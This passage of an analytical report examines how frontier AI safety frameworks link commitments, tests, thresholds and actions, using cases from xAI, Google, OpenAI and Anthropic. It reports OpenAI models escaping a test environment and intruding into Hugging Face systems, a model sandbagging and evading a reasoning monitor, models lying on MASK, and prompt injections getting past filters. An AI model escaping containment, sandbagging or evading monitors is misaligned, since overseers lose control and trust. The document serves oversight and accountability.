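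Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only in hindsight, to three published incidents. TRACE also needs a realistic setting to compare with the test, and they acknowledge that specially built red-team scenarios may have none. Many tests of weapons capabilities would probably have the same problem, and auditors would have to call their results undetermined. That is still useful to know, because a system card would otherwise report the same result as a pass.

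### Whether the result belongs to the released model

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test on evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards, the model had refused throughout. Copying only the first result into a trace matrix, without naming the variant, would record a serious weakness that OpenAI had already fixed, while the result with production safeguards would not show on its own that the model itself had needed fixing.

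Developers also apply conclusions about one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose alignment risk Anthropic had assessed as very low. This is reasonable if the new model is weaker and shows no new problems, but the new conclusion then depends on the old one. In its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. That change casts doubt on the July conclusion about Opus 5.

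### Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google defended the release of an upgrade to Deep Think by pointing to evaluations of an earlier model. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends much more computation on a problem before it answers. Google announced the Gemini 3 version in November 2025 and gave it to safety testers before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. On 12 February it released the upgrade, which Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* called "major".

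The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the earlier preview of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%, at 100 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, as *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports. The increase from 45.1% to 84.6% is still very large.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in the version then in force, required a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. Yet the document Google published with the upgrade, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), covers only capability benchmarks. For example, it reports gold-medal-level performance on the theory problems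 of the International Chemistry Olympiad, but no test of whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher argues that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model since the upgrade, which would mean that subscribers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Mowshowitz also reports that the upgrade was a configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

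In the new card, Google DeepMind reports a full assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro that focused on Deep Think mode. It found that the model was below the alert thresholds in every domain except cyber. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the cyber alert threshold, and further testing found that the new model was below the cyber capability threshold. After accounting for the extra compute Deep Think uses, the model did considerably worse on the cyber tests with the mode than without it.

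So the upgrade was probably no more dangerous than Google believed, and the public record doesn't prove that Google broke its commitment. The passage requires Google to carry out an assessment but doesn't say when to publish it, and the card doesn't give the dates of the tests. The trace link still failed, because for a week the only published evaluations Google could point to were of a different model. In its first reply, Google told outsiders that this was the right model.

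According to Mowshowitz, Google's corrected position was that the framework didn't strictly require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would share them soon. That is hard to reconcile with Google's description of the upgrade as major. By contrast, The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, came out with a model card that included a safety review under the framework. But Fortune had found in April 2025 that Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and had been promising one for at least a week.

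Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were overlooking the main issue. A model's abilities now depend on how much computation someone spends on each answer, so anyone willing to pay could already have built a system around existing models that outperformed Deep Think. Brown suggested that developers test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per problem. If that were standard practice, testing a new mode would reveal little that the original tests had missed.

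Brown's argument supports better tests, but it is a weak defence of the missing ones. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already build something equivalent, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way from the start, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Brown also responded when people still believed the upgrade used the old model. Either way, a trace matrix should record the amount of computation along with the model's name.

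Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) makes this kind of dispute harder for outsiders to win. A new version of a model now needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Outsiders can see a jump on a public benchmark, but they can't know whether Google holds that belief.

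### When monitoring replaces a test

Developers argue that testing before release is the wrong tool for some risks. OpenAI, for example, says that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring after release. An influence operation may use hundreds of accounts to post messages that look harmless one at a time. The harm comes from the coordination and the audience, which a test of the model's answers would not detect. A company that can see how its accounts behave over several weeks has a much better chance of detecting the operation.

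The argument is convincing for influence operations, but less so for manipulation within a single long conversation, which a developer can test for in advance. Monitoring also can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices it, and it doesn't work for models whose weights are public.

Where monitoring does replace a test, it needs the same trace links as a test would. "We monitor for misuse" is too vague, because a company that found nothing might have had nothing to find or might have looked badly. The company should therefore test the monitoring itself. Here is an invented example of a complete row:

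| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Detect coordinated influence campaigns that use the company's models |
| Test | Every three months, staff run 20 simulated campaigns without warning the monitoring team |
| Test threshold | The team finds at least 16 within 14 days |
| Required action | If it finds fewer, restrict automated bulk use until it passes a repeat test |
| Responsible party | The head of threat intelligence |

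The results should go into a dated public report, along with the number of real campaigns the team found. Part of this would fit in the documentation OpenAI already promises in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If one of those conditions were a certain number of undetected campaigns in the quarterly test, a bad result would force OpenAI to reconsider the release.

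## From a test score to a threshold

In the invented monitoring test, the team passes if it finds at least 16 of 20 simulated campaigns, so anyone who sees the result can tell whether it passed. Real evaluations seldom have such a clear rule. Developers turn a score into a finding about a capability threshold in three ways, some of which leave outsiders much less to check than others.

| Design | How it works | Example | What an outsider can verify |
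|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The developer releases a model only if its score is on the right side of a published limit | xAI's 2025 limit on lying | Whether the reported score meets the limit and, if the benchmark is public, whether the score is right |
| Warning scores | A score past a set level triggers further review or precautionary safeguards | OpenAI's cyber tests | Whether the model set off the warning, if the level is public, and whether a review followed |
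| Overall judgement | People weigh all the evidence and decide | xAI's 2026 framework | Who decided, when, and what evidence they cited |

Some developers combine these designs. OpenAI uses its test thresholds as warning scores, but its finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider who knew every score and warning level still couldn't predict the finding, because other evidence might outweigh the scores.

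Ideally, a developer would decide how much risk it was willing to accept and then work out which score corresponded to that risk. SaferAI found that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which suggests that few could do this yet. The published thresholds tend to be an expert's score or a round fraction.

### Ruling a capability out

A test that is easier than the real task can rule a capability out, but it can't establish that a model has it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could carry out a certain kind of attack. A model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time. A model without it would still pass 40% of the time, because the test leaves out the hardest parts of an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes has the ability is:

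(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 37%

If the model fails, the chance falls to 2%. A failure nearly settles the question, while a pass leaves it open.

Now suppose models improve until 90% of those without the dangerous ability pass too. A pass then leaves the estimate at 21%, almost unchanged. Researchers call such a test saturated. A failure is still somewhat informative, but hardly any models will fail.

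Failing a test also shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. OpenAI partly addresses this by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which explains an apparent dip in its published score. GPT-5.3-Codex did so 8.3% of the time. The counting rule is sensible, but it means the published score is not the one OpenAI uses for its decision.

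OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement in the same system card is a typical rule-out. High capability in this category means performing like a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on coding tasks from its own repository and on 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the first test and slightly worse on the second. OpenAI ruled out High but didn't state what score would have prevented this. Each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points, so a small change in the number solved could matter a lot if the score were close to the cutoff.

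Once a model passes every rule-out test, the developer can build harder tests, assume that the model has the capability, or argue from other evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having the capability in cybersecurity. But in the Frontier Governance Framework, it describes this as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", and doesn't promise to do it every time.

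Commercial pressure can most easily influence a decision when the developer argues from other evidence. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders can't confirm this when a decision rests on an argument and the developer hasn't specified in advance what would count against it.

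A developer can also compare a new model with models already on the market. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 53% of the hacking challenges in CyBench, a public benchmark, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase cyber risk, because it didn't exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". Such a comparison can show that a release adds little to what attackers already have, but not that what they have is safe. If every developer reasoned this way, capabilities could rise a long way in small steps without anyone reporting a crossed threshold.

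### Two expert baselines in biology

The biology results for GPT-5.3-Codex show how hard it is to get a single finding from several tests. OpenAI compared the model with human experts on three of them, using a different kind of baseline each time.

| Evaluation | Questions | Expert baseline | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 350 | 22.1% (median expert) | Above |
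| ProtocolQA, rewritten for open-ended answers | 108 | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Similar to GPT-5.2-Codex |

So the model beats a typical expert at working out what went wrong in a virology experiment, but does worse than one at finding the error in a published laboratory protocol. Both results are less certain than they look. OpenAI ran ProtocolQA without web browsing to stop the model from looking up the answers, so a user with a browser might get more help than the score indicates. The expert baselines are also rough, because only nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA and twelve took TroubleshootingBench. With twelve scores, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best.

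OpenAI publishes no rule in the biology section for combining these results. The model would qualify as High on its virology score if beating the experts on any one test were enough, but its protocol score would disqualify it if it had to beat them on every test, as it had to pass every cyber test. OpenAI says it treats the model as High because it did the same for other models in the GPT-5 series, and the new scores had no visible effect on the decision.

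That errs on the side of caution, so it does no harm here. It would matter if OpenAI wanted to remove the High label from a later model, because outsiders wouldn't know which result could justify removing it.

xAI drew a different conclusion from a similar split. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model scores 28.7% on the text questions of a virology test, above the 22.1% expert baseline, and 19.9% on finding errors in protocols, below a baseline of 38.4%. xAI concluded that the model "does not meaningfully change the risk landscape" because it was weaker than Grok 4. It did keep its filters for biological and chemical questions. The two companies may both be right about their own models, but neither has published a rule that an auditor could apply to the other's results.

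### xAI's limit on lying

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a rule that anyone could apply. A model was fit for deployment only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI gave no reason for choosing one half.

MASK has 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester gives the model an incentive to lie and records its answer. In a separate conversation, the tester asks about the same matter neutrally to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

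These are the results xAI published over the next three months:

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

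xAI dated the card for Grok Code Fast 1 six days after the framework. It wrote that the score did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Earlier in the same card, xAI explains that it ran MASK and most of its other usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. It therefore gave one account of the model's use as a reason to run the test and a different one as a reason to disregard the result.

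AI Lab Watch points out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the rule made no exception for particular uses. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk for a coding agent, which acts on its own, than for a chatbot.

In xAI's defense, its framework introduces the thresholds only as ones it "may utilize", although the sentence containing the limit has no such qualification. xAI also suspected that its safety training had raised the score by teaching the model to answer every request that wasn't clearly prohibited. If so, MASK was partly measuring obedience. That would be a good reason to change the rule, but xAI released the model without changing it.

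The coding argument doesn't apply to Grok 4 Fast, which is a general-purpose model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports the 63% without mentioning the limit, and adds that a short instruction to be truthful cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The released model's system prompt contained no such instruction, although xAI's framework lists telling models not to deceive as a safeguard. The model therefore has four scores, two on each side of the limit, and the rule doesn't specify which one counts.

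xAI's other numerical limit, on answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry (fewer than 1 in 20), has a similar problem. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of those about biology, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the system. The first figure is within the limit and the second isn't. The model itself might have refused some of the questions that got past the filter, so neither figure is clearly the one to compare with the limit.

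### How precise is 49%?

Gallagher says Grok 4.1 has an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but xAI's card lists 0.49 as the dishonesty rate, so the model did pass. If 49% had been the honesty rate, the model would have lied on 51% of the questions and failed.

The result was still very close. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Grok 4.1 this is √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about three points either way. The score is therefore compatible with an underlying rate from about 46% to 52%.

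This treats the 1,000 questions as a sample of all the situations in which someone might press the model to lie. xAI uses MASK in its framework as a sign of how the model behaves elsewhere, and for that purpose the test isn't precise enough to distinguish 49% from 51%. xAI could reply that its rule concerns only the score on MASK, and on that reading 49% passes.

A model with an underlying rate of 51% would score below 50% about one time in four. If its developer could test it three times, with new questions each time, it would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. A hard cut-off therefore needs a rule about repeat tests and a margin for error. To be reasonably confident that the underlying rate was below 50%, xAI would have had to require a score of about 47% or lower. It could have shrunk this margin to one point by using about 9,600 questions.

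None of this helps Grok Code Fast 1. Its 71.9% is about 15 standard errors above the limit, so chance can't explain it.

A cut-off also doesn't take into account whether a model scores better or worse than the one before it. Grok 4 had scored 43%, six points better than Grok 4.1, so Grok 4.1 was probably less honest, but this had no consequence under xAI's rule.

### How the number disappeared

xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in the framework it wrote to comply with California's law, dated 30 December. The following April, it reported a much better result of 27% for Grok 4.20, but on a "modified version" of MASK, and it didn't explain the changes. For comparison it listed Grok 4 at 43%, the same figure it had published for the original test. Unless the changes made no difference to Grok 4, xAI was comparing scores from two different tests.

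On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limits. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI also says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document contains no tiers. That sentence is identical to one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which came out a month earlier and does have tiers, so xAI probably copied it.

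xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The card cites the June framework, but that document contains no such thresholds. xAI may have thresholds that it hasn't published. A trace matrix would list the link as "not public", since nobody outside the company can tell how far below the thresholds the model scored.

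xAI had also changed the honesty test again. Its new version, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%. The correction is reasonable, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, and it suggests that the original test may have exaggerated the dishonesty of the 2025 models. But xAI didn't publish new scores for those models, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the grading and how much from better training. A 50% limit would be useless on the new scale. xAI could have set a lower one, and then readers would know whether a near-tripling from one model to the next was a problem.

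### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which is met if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

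The decision was cautious because Anthropic didn't wait for proof. A threshold that can be met by a forecast leaves more time to build safeguards than one that can be met only once the capability has arrived. But the finding is difficult to audit because, by Anthropic's own description, no test of a current model could have produced it.

Five days earlier, METR had published an outside assessment of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The shared subject makes it the obvious candidate for a trace link, but the dates alone don't show that Anthropic relied on it. It could also support only part of the decision, because it assessed the situation in October, while the decision also rested on what Anthropic expected from future models.

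Anthropic could have made the decision traceable by writing down the test in advance. For example, it could have committed to measuring the rate of improvement on a fixed set of tasks every three months, and to treating the threshold as met if the rate doubled or if its published forecast showed a doubling within a year. An outsider couldn't verify the forecast when it was published, but could compare it with the results a year later.

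An earlier review shows how much access matters when a finding rests on judgement. The section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This evidence included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

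Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished evidence with METR through other collaborations. A reader with only the public report could have noticed the argument was thin, but could not have checked the internal tests or full survey results behind it.

### Numbers and judgement

The xAI case is a good argument for publishing numerical limits, even though xAI chose a poor one. AI Lab Watch wrote that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", and the limit would have allowed a model that lies on 49% of the questions, which is hardly reassuring. But because xAI had published the limit, anyone could see that the model's score of 71.9% exceeded it. Under the June 2026 framework, xAI could release a model with the same score without contradicting anything it had written. A numerical limit also lets the developer's own staff know months before a launch what result would stop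 it.

The objections to numerical limits are serious too. Tests saturate quickly. On the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the human baseline is 61%, while Grok 4 scored 87% and Grok 4.20 scored 91%. A limit set at the human level would have been out of date before either model came out. A developer can also game a limit, for instance by adding an honesty instruction during the test and leaving it out of the product. A cut-off can also give a false impression of precision, as the three-point margin at 49% shows.

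Judgement avoids some of these problems. People can discount a saturated test, notice that a model was playing a role, or act on a trend before any single score looks alarming, as Anthropic did. But they can use the same freedom to explain away a bad result, and an outsider usually can't tell good reasons from convenient ones.

A developer could keep most of the benefits of both a fixed rule and staff judgement by limiting how staff can use their judgement. A score past the published cutoff would count as reaching the threshold, whatever the staff thought of the test. Staff could also declare a threshold reached on other evidence. To set aside a bad score, the developer would have to publish its reasons before release and rewrite the rule for future models. Under these rules, xAI would have needed to add an exemption for coding models to its framework, defend it in public, and give a different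 explanation for Grok 4 Fast.

The main drawback would be false alarms, which become more common as tests saturate. A developer tired of them might set the line so high that no model would ever cross it. The developer should therefore publish the line next to its current models' scores, so that readers can see how far below the line those models are.

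## From a crossed threshold to an action and a responsible party

The last two links are what a developer will do once it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and who is responsible for doing it. These should be easy to specify, because they need no science, only a decision made in advance. But developers often word the action so that it depends on a later judgement, and they may leave the final decision to an executive who can set aside the experts' advice.

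### What the developer must do

Some frameworks describe the required safeguards in advance, some commit the developer to working them out later, and some require the developer to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does all of these, depending on the risk and the level.

| Level | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Security controls only |
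| Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | The same | The same |

In the High row, OpenAI lists security practices that it "will require", including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock incident response and regular checks by outside auditors. An assessor could ask for evidence of each one. OpenAI also lists safeguards against misuse and misalignment, but it offers these as illustrations and warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist, so a missing safeguard doesn't show a breach.

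The Critical row contains no safeguards. When version 2 of the framework came out in April 2025, AI Lab Watch noticed that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response at that level. OpenAI promises to stop, which is sensible when nobody knows what would make a model safe, but the promise lasts only until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the specification or to have built anything, so in principle it could end the halt just by writing a document. A separate passage narrows this gap by requiring models at Critical to have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

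Other developers have combined the same kinds of action differently. The entries below come from 2025 frameworks, all of which the companies have since replaced.

| Framework | Safeguards described in advance | Safeguards left for later | Duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A detailed standard called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") | The next standard, ASL-4 | Pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready; Anthropic has since removed its pause commitment |
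| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | A recommended level of security for each capability level | The safeguards for a particular model | No general release until an internal body accepts the case that the model is safe |
| xAI, August 2025 | Refusals and filters | | Only in an emergency |

Google DeepMind's rule puts release on hold, while OpenAI's halt clause covers development. The difference matters because a hold on release does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

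### "As appropriate"

Two OpenAI frameworks prescribe different actions for nearly the same finding. The Frontier Governance Framework's description of Tier 3 for cyber offence matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. A model with those abilities triggers a halt under the Preparedness Framework, but under the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations", which it tailors to the model and its deployment "as appropriate". If OpenAI considers the residual risk acceptable, it may approve the model for continued development and internal use.

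An auditor can check a commitment to halt training by asking whether training stopped. If the commitment is to "appropriate" mitigations, the auditor can check only that OpenAI did something and considered it enough. The Frontier Governance Framework's one firm rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, but OpenAI sets that level and gives no figure for it.

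A trace matrix covering both documents would therefore list a firm action in one row and a partial action in the other for the same model. OpenAI presents the document with the looser wording as its framework under California's law.

### What competitors do

A company may fear that its caution will achieve nothing if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

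OpenAI must announce the change, which makes this clause easier to audit. If it has made no announcement, the original requirement still applies, and an auditor can hold the company to it. The other conditions are harder to audit. Comparing two companies' safeguards requires information that neither fully publishes, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has "meaningfully" increased.

Competitors can also affect a decision without OpenAI announcing that they did. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If similar models are already on the market, the group could conclude that a new one adds little risk and accept weaker safeguards for it. OpenAI would have nothing to announce because this is part of its ordinary test.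 An outsider could detect the effect only by reading the group's reasoning, which OpenAI keeps internal.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind went further in version 2.0, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That makes a missing safeguard very hard to criticise, because Google could point to a competitor that lacked it too.

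### The July incident and the meaning of Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Critics soon argued that OpenAI's halt clause should already apply.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
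- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) that several experts thought the July models met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the threshold had been met. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

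Johnson also noted that OpenAI might disagree because the flaws in the July incident may not have covered "all severity levels". That objection applies only to the first condition, since the second doesn't mention severity. The first condition also refers to "many" systems, and one incident can't show what a model would do against many. A single attack could satisfy the second condition, so the experts' case is stronger there. It still depends on whether the attack was "novel" and the target "hardened", terms the framework doesn't define.

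OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. It later described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently hadn't put the unreleased July model at that level. Its posts about Astra don't explain why the July model wasn't designated Critical. A trace matrix should record the threshold finding for the July model as "not public", because OpenAI may well have a good explanation in its files.

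### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the July incident. The company's decisions about Astra over the next few weeks will be the first public test of a halt clause at the framework's top level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks | A halt only if one of the models was Critical |
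| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | A halt if Astra was Critical; extra safeguards if OpenAI forecast that it would be |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued smaller ones | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | Specified safeguards, if Astra was Critical |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | A halt until it had specified safeguards |
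| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk |

It's unclear whether OpenAI's two-week pause had anything to do with its framework's commitment to pause at Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that commitment and describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's September post places the pause after the July incident and explains it as time to harden its training infrastructure. Neither OpenAI post gives a start or end date, so the pause may have ended before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

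Fortune also reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra was a Critical risk. In its post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. An auditor should use OpenAI's wording, because the date of the finding determines when the company had to halt.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause on only those activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical, and some Astra training continued throughout August because it met the new requirements.

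OpenAI could defend this in two ways, although it hasn't said which it relies on. It could argue that the halt clause didn't apply until it formally found Astra to be Critical, on 1 September. The text allows this, but it fits badly with OpenAI's earlier practice. In February, the company applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it couldn't rule High out. By the same reasoning, it should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August.

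The other defence is that OpenAI had already specified the safeguards, and that doing so would have ended any halt. On 18 August, it published a long list of new requirements, including stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by a model and a rule that no single break-in should give a model access to the internet. OpenAI didn't present this list as the Critical standard that its framework called for. The closest thing to that standard is a section of the September post headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", which appeared four days after the large training run restarted.

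The order of those last steps weakens the trace chain. If OpenAI had designated Astra Critical before restarting the run, it would have needed to show that it had specified the safeguards first. Instead it restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, and then made the designation. OpenAI says it had put the new safety and security requirements in place by then. That may be true, but on 28 August no outsider could have checked it against a published standard.

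None of this proves a breach, and OpenAI did make considerable sacrifices to slow down. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also held back its largest run for weeks when nobody outside the company could have forced it to. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI probably took the purpose of the halt clause seriously but interpreted its wording loosely.

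### From Critical to release in two days

The evidence for the Critical finding was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a goal and no further guidance, and it produced working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion.

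Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying users and developers would get it within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

The framework allows a release at Critical if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains a lot of evidence on whether they do, much of it encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without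 its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

However, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of protection in case Astra is misaligned. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on dangerous-knowledge questions and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether the model succeeds.

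OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, responds that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a fair point about how Astra tends to behave, but it is less reassuring about how much protection the monitoring would give if Astra did misbehave.

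Readers can weigh these results but can't compare them with a standard, because OpenAI doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for a Critical model or how much loss of monitorability would have delayed the release. The system card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold descriptions of jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI can't publish its pass marks.

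### The framework that OpenAI expected to update

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was planned. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later under version 2 of the framework, before the rewrite appeared.

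OpenAI appears not to have published a version 3 of its framework by mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes how the company currently contains models during research, tests their alignment for internal use and protects against misuse after release, but it isn't a new version of the framework.

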